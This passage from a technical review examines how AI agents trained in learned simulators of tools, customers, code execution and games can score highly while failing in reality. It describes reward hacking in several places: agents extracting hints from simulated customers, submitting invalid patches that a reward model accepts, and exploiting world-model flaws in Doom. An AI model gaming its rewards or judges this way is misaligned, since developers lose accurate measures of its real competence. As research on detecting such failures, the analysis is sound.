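The small model also replaced a group of large models in a pipeline that generates new environments. This raised the number of environments that passed the pipeline's quality filter from 191 to 204 and cost less than a tenth as much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because the filter's data overlap in distribution with the model's training data. They did not train agents in the resulting environments.

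A more basic objection to the constrained simulator is that it needs the source code of every tool, and anyone who has the code can usually run it and get the right answer every time. Predicting a tool's output is then worthwhile only if the code is hard to run, for instance because it depends on a system that is no longer available. Simia-RL is meant for cases in which nobody has written the code, and EnvSimBench doesn't test those.

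### From one step to fifty

Other studies report much higher accuracy than EnvSimBench. The figure of about 99% per step that Li and colleagues quote in their survey comes from *From Word to World*, which tested fine-tuned simulators. The best of them correctly predicted 99.9% of steps in the household simulation ALFWorld and 98.6% in SciWorld, a set of science experiments.

General models given only three examples in their prompt did far worse, scoring 57% to 77% in ALFWorld. On StableToolBench, a collection of tool calls with open-ended responses, none matched a single response exactly, while the fine-tuned models matched 49%. Simia-RL's set-up is closer to the prompted models than to the fine-tuned ones. But an exact match is a strict standard for Simia-RL, because an office it invents only has to be coherent and follow the right rules.

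Small error rates add up over a long attempt. If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 50, that is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so about 60% of 50-step attempts would contain no error. At SciWorld's 98.6%, it would be about 49%.

In practice, errors aren't independent, partly because some tasks are harder to simulate than others. Suppose the simulator never errs on half the tasks and errs on 2% of steps on the other half. The average is still 1%, and 68% of all attempts are now free of errors, but only 36% of attempts at the harder tasks are. GRPO groups attempts at the same task and compares them, so the errors are concentrated in certain groups, where they can easily determine which behaviour gets reinforced.

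Errors also lead to further errors. Li and colleagues measured accuracy by giving the model the real history before each prediction, but in a simulated attempt the history contains the model's own earlier mistakes. Once the simulator has confirmed a meeting that shouldn't exist, it has to keep treating that meeting as real to stay consistent, and the 99% figure no longer applies to the remaining steps.

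Which errors occur also depends on the agent. Li and colleagues replayed agents' simulated attempts at TextWorld, a text adventure game. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated attempt, but only 69% of the replays worked. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, every simulated attempt and every replay succeeded. The average across seven agents was about 92%, which obscures these differences.

The TextWorld results also show why pⁿ can be too low. The simulator matched the real response on 71% of steps. If every mismatch had affected the outcome, only 3% of ten-step attempts would have been unaffected. Most mismatches evidently made no difference, and Li and colleagues note that different wordings can describe the same state in TextWorld.

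Randomness adds another problem for GRPO. Simia-RL runs o4-mini at a temperature of 1.0, so its responses vary from one call to the next. The simulator may report that a meeting room is free in one attempt and taken in another. Identical actions can then earn different rewards, and the policy learns from differences that are due to chance. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which also trains agents with simulated tools, addresses this by storing past calls and their responses in the simulator's prompt, so that it can give an equivalent call the same answer. This makes the attempts comparable, but it also repeats any error in the first answer.

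### Longer predictions and estimates of progress

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three general models on websites and desktop software: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Test | Number of samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the real next page from two similar ones | 100 | 77–86% |
| Write a complete plan that agrees with the software's tutorial | 40 | 50–65% |
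| Pick the more promising of two partial attempts | 98 | 84–87% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that language models predict single steps well but perform poorly over long horizons. However, the scores for the two are not directly comparable. Guessing would get 50% on the tests with two options but probably close to zero on the planning test. The planning test also depends on knowledge of where the menus are, which is different from keeping track of a state over many steps. With relevant tutorials in the prompt, the planning scores rose to between 85% and 95%, but the grader also used tutorials as its reference, so the models had been given much of the answer.

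Better evidence comes from experiments on how far ahead an agent should look. A model predicts the results of several possible actions, the agent takes the most promising one, and the real environment responds. Predicting more than two steps ahead lowered the success rate without tutorials, but with them the rate kept rising up to about three steps. The real environment's response corrects the model after every action, whereas Simia-RL has no such correction during an entire attempt, which can last 25 turns or more.

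The third test is the closest to reward estimation. The models compared two real partial attempts and picked the wrong one about one time in seven. Simia-RL's judge has a different and arguably harder job, because it must judge a single attempt without another to compare it with, and the evidence in that attempt is simulated.

### Errors shared by the simulator and the judge

If an agent tries to book a meeting at a time the real calendar would refuse, the simulator could still reply that the event was created. The judge, o4-mini, would then read the transcript, find the confirmation and give a reward of 1. The OfficeBench prompt instructs the judge not to trust the agent's claim to have finished and to look for evidence in the interaction history. But the published prompt gives the judge nothing else to check, and the strongest evidence in that history is the simulator's false confirmation.

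A second check normally helps because it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports success in 5% of failed attempts, and the judge normally accepts 10% of failed attempts as successes. If the errors were independent, both would occur in 0.5% of failed attempts. But if the judge accepts nearly every false report of success, both occur in almost 5%, and the judge adds hardly any protection.

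Using a different model as the judge would solve only part of the problem. If o4-mini is wrong about how calendars work, it may write a wrong response and later accept it as correct, whereas a different model might catch the error. But that model would still judge from the same transcript, which would give it no reason to reject a false confirmation that looks plausible.

Regrading the transcripts by hand would not reveal the mistake either. The meeting exists in the simulated office, so even a faultless judge would give the attempt a 1. Q_s, in the earlier breakdown of the gap between training score and real success, is the score a faultless judge would give the simulated attempts. The mistake therefore counts as a difference between the environments, Q_s − Q_r, and the measured reward error can be zero while the training score greatly overstates real success. Replaying the agent's actions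 in OfficeBench would expose the mistake. The researchers had that software and tested the policy in it during and after training, but they report no replays of its simulated attempts.

A separate record of the state would also give the judge something to check. In one EnvSimBench case, the real program returned an error, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded "Workout scheduled successfully". Its list of state changes was still correct and contained no new workout. A judge that read only the response would have seen a success, but it could have caught the mistake by looking for the workout in the recorded state.

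## Simulated users: rising reward and falling competence

The simulated airline has a database, a separate record that Simia-RL's judge lacked, so the agent earns no reward for a false confirmation. But a language model still plays the customer, and the agent can learn to exploit that model's habits during training even if the database and the scoring rule have no flaws.

Suppose a simulated customer's instructions are to ask for a later flight, to accept a cancellation and a new booking if a change is impossible, and to pay no more than $400. A real customer would probably mention the limit only after seeing a price. The simulator has all three points in its prompt, and the right opening question may get it to recite them at once. An agent that finds such a question can book the right flight without learning how to find out what a real customer wants.

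The final check blocks some shortcuts. If the simulated customer gives in and accepts the wrong flight, the database ends in the wrong state and the attempt scores 0. A customer who gives in helps the agent only when the customer's instructions say to resist the correct outcome. For example, if the rules forbid a refund and the customer is supposed to insist on one three times, a simulator that stops asking after the first refusal leaves the database correctly unchanged, so the agent earns full reward without having to keep refusing under pressure.

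Better grading wouldn't reveal either shortcut, because the agent did reach the correct state. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as the environment's transition function, since the user's reply determines what the agent observes next. On that view, an unrealistic customer is a transition error, which increases Q_s − Q_r but leaves the reward error at zero.

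### LOGIGEN's experiment with two temperatures

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of exploitation. LOGIGEN generates customer-service tasks, each with its own database, business rules and correct final state. The simulated customer works from a description of the customer's goal that omits tool names and solution steps.

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen-32B by reinforcement learning on a subset of the tasks. Unlike their main models, it did not first learn to imitate about 3,000 successful conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in two training runs, one at a sampling temperature of 0.1 and the other at 1.0. (A low temperature makes a model give nearly the same reply every time.) They then used τ²-Bench to test the policies from successive points in training. One set of tests used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, and the other used GPT-4.1, which neither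 policy had trained with.

The policy trained at temperature 0.1 earned higher training rewards than the one trained at temperature 1.0, and reached them sooner. Its test scores stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but with GPT-4.1 they rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. The temperature 1.0 policy's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other policy.

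A developer who watched only the training reward and the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 would have had no reason to stop at step 700. The scores with GPT-4.1 have the same shape as the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues, although their experiments used a faulty reward model and this one used a program that compares databases.

Zeng and colleagues call the effect "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that elicit hints or favourable replies. The curves show that the policy specialised in one simulated customer, but not how. The policy could also have stopped asking certain questions because DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely made them necessary, which would lower its scores with GPT-4.1. Counting how many details the customer volunteers at each checkpoint would help distinguish the two explanations. Zeng and colleagues report no repeated runs, and GPT-4.1 is only a substitute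 for real customers.

The experiment also affects how to read LOGIGEN's main result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-Bench for its best 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both in training and in that test. The comparison table lists GPT-5 at 80.0%, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer, so the two scores are not directly comparable. LOGIGEN's score may well be sound, because the main model trained at temperature 1.0, the setting that held up better with an unfamiliar customer.

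### Why a predictable customer is easier to overfit

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Sampling at temperature T raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

Sampling at T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Sampling at T = 0.1 raises each one to the tenth power, which can turn a small preference into near-certainty. For example, if the agent asks a question and a single token determines whether the customer reveals its price limit (60%) or withholds it (40%), the odds at T = 0.1 become 0.6¹⁰ to 0.4¹⁰, so the customer reveals the limit about 98% of the time.

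Lowering the simulated customer's temperature makes tricks more reliable, especially long ones. If a trick needs five particular replies from the customer in a row, it works in 8% of attempts at temperature 1.0 and 92% at temperature 0.1. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that is consistently rewarded, so the agent learns the trick much faster with the customer at temperature 0.1.

The agent also gets less practice with other replies. LOGIGEN's main training runs sampled a group of eight attempts per task. If the agent asks the question in all eight, at least one customer withholds the limit in 98% of groups at temperature 1.0, but in only 13% at temperature 0.1. At the lower temperature, the agent therefore gets little reward for coping with reluctant customers, and an update that makes it worse at this barely reduces its training reward.

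Raising the temperature can't supply behaviour the model hardly ever produces. If the customer would reveal the limit 99% of the time even at temperature 1.0, only 8% of groups would contain a reluctant customer. Zeng and colleagues therefore call temperature an initial step, and suggest using several models as customers, more varied personas, and users who interrupt or make mistakes.

By itself, the lower training reward at temperature 1.0 is weak evidence of overfitting, because a more erratic customer may be harder to serve. The later decline with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence.

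### ARGUS and illusory successes

How often do simulated customers break their instructions in conversations that count as successes? Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, measured this on τ³-Bench, a corrected version of τ²-Bench. They define an *illusory success* as a conversation in which the agent completes the task although the simulator violated at least one rule of conduct. The judge checks 12 kinds of error, such as inventing facts, breaking a constraint or ending the conversation too early. The reported share is

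illusory successes / all successes

Zheng and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but the agent did reach the correct final state, so no scorer marked a failure as a success.

Between 48.1% and 60.6% of successes were illusory with five existing methods of simulating a customer, compared with 33.6% with the ARGUS simulator. ARGUS keeps the customer's goals in an explicit stack. Before each reply, a language model adds a goal, removes a completed one, modifies one or leaves the stack unchanged, and a second step writes the message from the updated stack. The most common error was breaking a constraint, at 39% to 47% for the other simulators and 22% for ARGUS.

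Zheng and colleagues found that in many illusory successes, the simulator disclosed key information too early or compromised unconditionally when the agent struggled. But the share of illusory successes does not estimate how many successes would disappear with a well-behaved customer, because it counts every success that contains a violation, whether or not the violation helped. Some violations hurt the agent, such as when the customer forgets one of its own requests. If violations mostly made tasks easier, a stricter simulator should lower the agent's success rate, but on the retail tasks ARGUS raised it with all six models that played the customer, by 1.5 to 21 points over the benchmark's own simulator. On the airline tasks, the success rate fell with four of the six models and rose slightly with the other two.

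It also does not measure failures with real people. Qwen3-235B played the agent in every conversation and also judged the simulators' conduct. Zheng and colleagues checked its judgments against their own annotations. They suggest that rewarding task success alone could teach agents to exploit a simulator's loopholes, but they trained simulators, not agents.

An agent's success rate is a poor guide to a simulator's quality. On an interactive benchmark built from MultiWOZ, a set of booking conversations, the agent succeeded 67.1% of the time with a small simulator from an earlier method and 61.2% of the time with an ARGUS simulator trained by imitation. But the earlier simulator followed its instructions less well. It scored 78.2% for conduct, compared with 85.2% for the ARGUS simulator, and in case studies it sometimes invented conditions for the task.

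### Training simulators on real conversations

A realistic simulated customer has to follow its instructions while also being vague, terse and inconsistent, as real customers are. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that a model trained as a helpful assistant makes a poor simulated user, because its training favours complete and well-structured messages. They also report that better assistants make worse simulators.

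Naous and colleagues trained their alternative, UserLM-8b, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. After removing near-duplicates, they used about 344,000 conversations. GPT-4o summarised in general terms what each user wanted, because a simulator with all the details in its prompt tends to repeat them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model then learned to predict the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker when the user would have stopped.

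UserLM-8b's opening messages were about as varied as those of real users, with 94.6% unique words on Naous and colleagues' measure compared with 94.0%. GPT-4o playing the user reached 74.4%. When GPT-4o was the assistant in conversations about coding and mathematics problems, it succeeded 74.6% of the time with a prompted simulator and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. In one example, the assistant solved a programming task when the prompted simulator stated it directly but failed when UserLM-8b paraphrased it.

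The assistant was the same in both cases, so at least 17 points of its success depended on which simulator played the user. Both figures come from simulated conversations, and a harder simulator is not necessarily more realistic. An 8-billion-parameter model might garble a detail that a person would get right. Finding out which figure is closer to the assistant's success with real users would require testing it with people on the same problems.

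Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, propose aligning the simulator with real users before training an agent against it. They support this with a variant of the simulation lemma that uses average errors instead of the worst case:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i)·δ_i

H is the number of turns, counted from i = 0 to H − 1, and R_max is the largest reward per turn. δ_i measures how much the simulator's replies at turn i differ in distribution from a real user's, averaged over the agent's conversations with real users. If δ is the same at every turn, the bound for seven turns is 28δ·R_max. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent gets a single reward at the end, so the same argument gives a bound of only 7δ·R_max. Because δ is averaged over the agent's own conversations, it can grow as the agent changes during training.

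In the experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model learned to tutor a simulated student in mathematics and to edit documents with a simulated user. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model simulated the user, either from a prompt alone or after alignment.

| Training of the agent | Mathematics, accuracy | Editing, similarity to target text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| With fixed old conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
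| With the prompted simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| With the aligned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

The editing result resembles LOGIGEN's decline. When a different model played the user, the agent trained with the prompted simulator performed worse than it had before training. Alignment's 2.2-point advantage in mathematics is less certain, because the prompted version's standard deviation across three runs was 3.4.

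These simulators also had the correct solution in their prompts. Wang and colleagues note that prompted simulators sometimes leak the solution or accept wrong answers. An agent rewarded for the right final answer could therefore learn to extract the solution from the simulated student instead of teaching the student.

According to the paper's main text, the aligned simulator learned from real human conversations, but according to the appendix, it learned to imitate messages from Qwen3-235B, which was prompted to act like a human user. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that a training simulator should resemble the user the agent will face. It provides no evidence that the simulator resembles people.

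Training a simulator to seem human can also fail in the same way as training an agent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewards a simulator for messages that a second model, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. When the discriminator stayed fixed, the simulator learned to exploit its flaws, and its conversations became easier to tell from real ones than without the reward. Retraining the discriminator during training prevented this, although a significant gap between simulated and real users remained.

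### Tests with unfamiliar simulators and with people

Suh and colleagues compared user simulators by training assistants against them and then having people use the assistants. All the simulators were based on Qwen2.5-14B. The simplest was prompted to role-play a user, and another was trained on real user messages from WildChat. A separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter assistant trained against each simulator with GRPO. Two language-model judges scored the conversations, and only the simulator varied.

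In the human study, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the better one. The table compares their choices with the judges' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Who played the user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
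|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second WildChat simulator, new to all assistants | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (share preferring it to the untrained assistant) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The role-play-trained assistant gained 20 points with its training partner, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only about half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small improvement is possible. The other assistant clearly beat the untrained one, and it beat the role-play-trained assistant in 57.3% of direct comparisons.

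The unfamiliar simulator ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but the role-play-trained one still gained 12 points with it. Part of that gain may come from the judges, since the same two judges scored the training conversations. People also did only writing tasks, whereas the simulated tests covered many kinds of request. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations and graded by three other models, the role-play-trained assistant won 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained one.

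Results can depend heavily on which unfamiliar simulator a developer chooses. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant against a role-playing simulator with varied personas, such as an impatient user. When tested with each of the three role-playing simulators, this assistant scored within about 1 point of the one trained on the WildChat simulator, but it was 6 points behind when tested with the second WildChat simulator. Prompted models tend to share cooperative habits, so an agent that exploits those habits can do well with all of them. LOGIGEN's experiment found a problem using GPT-4.1, which is also a prompted model, but steady scores would have been weaker evidence that there was no problem.

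*MIMESIS* (2026) uses a larger set of test users. Its simulator was trained on human conversations and with reinforcement learning on 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user simulator, under all nine user models held out from training. How well this predicts results with people depends on how much those nine models differ from one another.

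Using a stronger model to play the user doesn't solve the problem either. Suh and colleagues found no significant improvement when they switched to newer and larger role-playing models. Increasing model size did help with the simulator trained on real messages. When it grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistant won 56.8% of comparisons with the earlier one on WildBench.

Of these experiments, only Suh and colleagues' tested trained agents with people. The LOGIGEN, ARGUS and aligned-simulator results come from simulated users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, also used human evaluators, but to assess the simulator's messages rather than an agent. They trained the simulator with a judge that scores how hard a reply is to distinguish from the real user's, and it did better than earlier methods with both human and model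 evaluators.

The human evidence therefore concerns open-ended writing scored by language-model judges, not customer service scored by a database check. On WildBench, the choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where answers are right or wrong and the assistant's problem-solving ability probably matters most. An airline task also has a fixed correct outcome, but the agent has to learn from the customer what it is. Suh and colleagues leave such tasks to future work, citing the family of benchmarks that includes the airline one as an example.

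## SWE-World: predicting test results without running the code

If a coding agent edits real files, developers can test its final changes in the real software, even if a model generated every program output the agent saw. This makes reward error easier to measure for coding agents than for agents that work with simulated offices and customers.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the problem report and the project's files, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The attempt succeeds only if the patched code passes all the hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check that the problem is fixed, while others check that existing features still work.

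Running the tests normally requires a container, which packages the project with the right versions of the software it depends on. Many older projects no longer build, and reinforcement learning needs large numbers of containers at once. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents without containers.

### What runs and what a model predicts

In SWE-World, ordinary software carries out the agent's file operations, such as listing a folder, searching for a word or editing a line, so the code stays consistent with the agent's edits. When the agent runs a program or a test, a language model called the transition model predicts the printed output, the error messages and the exit code. After the agent submits its patch, a second language model, the reward model, writes a test report and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

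Both models receive the problem report, the agent's patch, the code to be run and the project developers' correct fix. They also receive a short analysis of the bug, which GLM-4.6 wrote with access to the correct fix. The reward model also receives the hidden tests. The agent receives neither the fix nor the tests.

The reward model's input leaves out the agent's reasoning and the predicted outputs from earlier steps, so a false confirmation can't mislead the reward model directly, as it could in Simia-RL. It can still mislead the agent, which may stop looking for the bug if the transition model predicts that a broken patch works.

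### Training the two predictors

Sun and colleagues first ran agents in real containers on problems from three public training sets. Each program run provided a command and its actual output as a training example for the transition model, and each finished attempt provided a patch and its actual test results as an example for the reward model. The final sets had 26,000 examples for the transition model and 21,000 for the reward model, with the latter split equally between successes and failures.

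Some versions also learned to reason before answering. As in DreamGym, a larger model (here Qwen3-235B) was shown the true result and wrote reasoning for it. Another model filtered out reasoning that revealed the result. Fine-tuning then taught Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters to produce both the reasoning and the result.

The reward follows the benchmark's rule, with one predicted failure enough to make it 0. If an attempt ends without a submission, for example because it runs out of turns, its reward is halved. The agent makes four attempts at each problem, and a variant of GRPO gives attempt i the advantage

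A_i = R_i − (average reward of the other three attempts)

Unlike the original formula, this one doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

### How often the predicted results are right

Sun and colleagues compared predicted rewards with the results of real test runs on attempts at SWE-bench Verified. The first two models in the table were only prompted. The last column can be calculated from the other three, which imply that about 55% of the attempts succeeded.

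| Reward model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failures credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.8% | 76.3% | 83.6% | 31% |
| SWE-World, 32B | 75.4% | 77.9% | 77.0% | 26% |
| SWE-World, 72B | 77.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 28% |

The 32B model, which supplied the reward in training, marks about a quarter of failed attempts as successes and almost a quarter of successful ones as failures. These error rates are high for a model that is given the correct fix and the tests. If they held for every policy, the average reward would rise by only about half a point for each point of increase in the real success rate. If the errors were also independent, about 70% of groups of four failed attempts would produce a misleading update.

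To evaluate the transition model, Sun and colleagues gave one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, either real or predicted program outputs and ran real tests on its final patches. It solved 68.4% of the problems with real outputs, 60.2% with the 72B model's predictions and 55.2% with the 32B model's. Reinforcement learning used a 32B transition model too, so the agent trained with a model of the size that lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by 13 points.

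### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Real tests determined all the success rates below.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2% | – |
| Imitation of credited attempts | 52.0% | 25.6% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| Best of eight attempts added | 68.2% | – |

Most of the gain came from imitating 5,700 attempts in which stronger models worked with predicted outputs and earned a predicted reward of 1. Sun and colleagues also collected 5,700 attempts in real containers with the same models and prompts. Imitating the real attempts gave a score of 51.4%, four problems fewer than the 52.2% from imitating the simulated ones in that experiment. The predictors' errors evidently did little harm at this stage, perhaps because a strong model's failed attempt still contains many sensible steps.

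After reinforcement learning, the larger agent solved 15 more problems and the smaller one 22 more. The experiments don't include reinforcement learning in real containers from the same starting point, so it is unknown how much performance the agents lost by training on predicted rewards. The larger agent solved two more problems than FrogBoss-32B, the best of the agents trained with real execution, which scored 54.6%, though Sun and colleagues write that their agents "significantly outperform" that group.

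The 68.2% result warrants more caution. To choose among eight attempts, the system queries the reward model three times about each and averages the results. Sun and colleagues describe no separate input for this step, so the reward model presumably still had the correct fix and the hidden tests, which wouldn't be available for a new bug. Two earlier scorers reached 59.4% and 59.6% in the same comparison, but their task was harder because they read only the agent's attempt.

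### A collapse after 20 steps

Sun and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward model that didn't reason before its verdict. After about 20 steps, the agent's attempts became much shorter. According to Sun and colleagues, the agent had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the reward model marked as correct. With 4,000 training examples, removing the reasoning lowered the reward model's accuracy from 71.2% to 57.8%. If the test attempts were the same as in the table above, always answering "pass" would have scored about 55%.

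With the reasoning version, the reward rose steadily and the attempts got shorter only gradually. The published training curves show reward and length but not real success, so a slower form of over-optimisation would not show up in them. The final score of 55.0% rules out a collapse, but an earlier checkpoint could have scored higher.

A scorer that is good at selecting attempts may still be unsafe as a training reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two scorers that read an agent's attempt without running anything. Using them to choose the best attempt raised success by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but reinforcement learning improved smoothly with the first scorer and collapsed with the second.

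Selection depends on which attempt scores highest, whereas GRPO uses the scores of the whole group. Shum and colleagues therefore also measured how often a random success outscores a random failure, and how closely scores match actual success rates (for example, whether attempts scored 0.9 succeed about 90% of the time). The first scorer scored 0.095 higher on the first measure, and its scores matched success rates about three times as closely. Two scorers are too few to tell which property prevented the collapse.

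### One patch, read and run

A real problem from Django, a web framework, shows how reading code can lead to a different conclusion than running it. The task was to print years before 1000 with two digits, so that 476 becomes "76". *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) discusses the first two patches below. The third is made up.

| Patch | Year 476 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| `'%02d' % (year % 100)` | 76 | 04 |
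| `format(year, "04d")[-2:]` | error | error |
| `str(year)[-2:]` | 76 | 4 |

The second patch crashes because this file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date. A scorer that reads the patch might assume that `format` is Python's built-in function, which would pad the year to "0476", and conclude that the last two characters are "76". Trying the expression in a separate Python session would support this mistake. Any test that runs the patched code inside Django exposes the crash, even if nobody knows the cause.

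The third patch fails only on an edge case. It works for 476 and 1984, but it formats the year 4 as "4" instead of "04". The patch would pass a test suite that tries only 476, but someone reading the code carefully may notice that it doesn't pad short years.

Real test suites have such gaps. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch that corrects how Django escapes special characters but omits a necessary change to the code that processes web addresses. The patch passes every existing test because none of them exercises that code.

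Better instructions can make a model more accurate at judging code without running it. Ugare and Chandra had Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether two patches would get the same test results. When the prompt required it to trace each test through the code and cite evidence, accuracy on 170 difficult pairs rose from 78.2% to 88.8%. On 200 ordinary patches, where the model could see the correct fix and the tests, accuracy reached 93.0%. Some of the remaining errors came from guessing what functions in outside libraries do from their names. Ugare and Chandra consider this close to reliable enough for a training reward, but they didn't train an agent on it, and training would favour patches that exploit those guesses.

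### Combining tests and readers

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on SWE-bench Verified without giving either the hidden tests. One scorer ran existing regression tests and new tests written by a second agent. The other was a model that read the whole attempt and predicted whether it was correct. A 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each problem. It solved 34.4% of the problems with a single attempt, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4%.

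| How the attempt was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| By running tests | 43.7% |
| By reading | 42.8% |
| By a combination | 51.0% |

On most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best wrong patches from the best correct ones, so many patches tied. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.

The reader gives finer scores, but the agent's account can influence it, as with the judges of web tasks. For one wrong patch to SymPy, a mathematics library, the reader predicted success while giving most attention to passages where the agent said the fix worked. When the reader received only the patch instead of the full attempt, its selections solved 37.6% of the problems, down from 42.8%. Jain and colleagues see this as evidence that it relies on the agent's thoughts. But the full attempt also contains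 real program outputs, which are legitimate evidence, so the drop doesn't prove that the reader was mostly responding to confident language.

The combined score for a patch is

s = (number of tests passed) + (reader's score)

but only for patches that the reader ranks among its top n. All others are excluded. The reader's score lies between 0 and 1, so among the remaining patches it only breaks ties.

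Suppose a correct patch passes 8 tests and the reader scores it 0.7. A second patch reads better, at 0.9, but fails on edge cases and passes only 6 tests. A third passes 9 because of a toxic test, but the reader scores it 0.1. Ranking by tests alone would select the third patch, and ranking by the reader alone would select the second. With n = 2, the top-n filter removes the third patch, and the correct patch wins with a combined score of 8.7 to 6.9. In the experiment, removing the filter lowered the result from 51.0% to 49.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on it.

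Another way to combine them is to make the model that reads the code prove its objections. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a code judge by reinforcement learning on programs of which 85% were wrong. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the judge could earn it by usually answering "wrong". Its training reward rose while its accuracy on separate validation examples stayed between 56% and 58%. In the revised scheme, rejecting a wrong program earned little unless the judge also supplied an input that made the program fail when run. The judge can still guess that a program is correct, because that verdict doesn't require a test input.

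### Flaws in the reference tests

SWE-World's accuracy figures measure agreement with SWE-bench Verified's tests, which sometimes pass incorrect patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so it may miss damage elsewhere. *UTBoost* (2025) found that 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified had insufficient tests. Of 584 patches that had passed on those problems, 92 (15.7%) failed UTBoost's stronger tests.

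The tests also reject some correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check for three bugs when the description covers only one.

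OpenAI also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the fixes or descriptions for some of the problems from memory, which makes absolute scores hard to interpret. Comparisons between versions of the same model, such as the one between simulated and real training attempts, are less affected because both versions had memorized the same material at the start.

Making a reward model better at predicting test results doesn't remove these faults. A perfect predictor would reject the correct fix with the unexpected function name and accept the incomplete Django patch, as the real tests do. SWE-World's 32B model accepts 26% of the patches that fail the tests. Some of those patches may therefore be correct, and some of the passing patches it rejects may be wrong. To find out how many, engineers would have to review the patches on which the model and the tests disagree.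 They would also need to review a sample of those on which both agree, because the model may have learned the tests' mistakes.

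## Robots and game agents trained inside learned simulators

Learned simulators for games and robots predict camera images or joint positions instead of text, but agents can exploit their errors during training too. In an early case, described in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), an agent played a scenario from the shooter game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs. The agent earned a point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

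Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model on them. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the actual game. The controller's input included the world model's internal memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the episode as an agent exploiting a flaw in its world model.

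Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature at which the world model sampled its predictions. Each score is an average over 100 games:

| Temperature | Imagined score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
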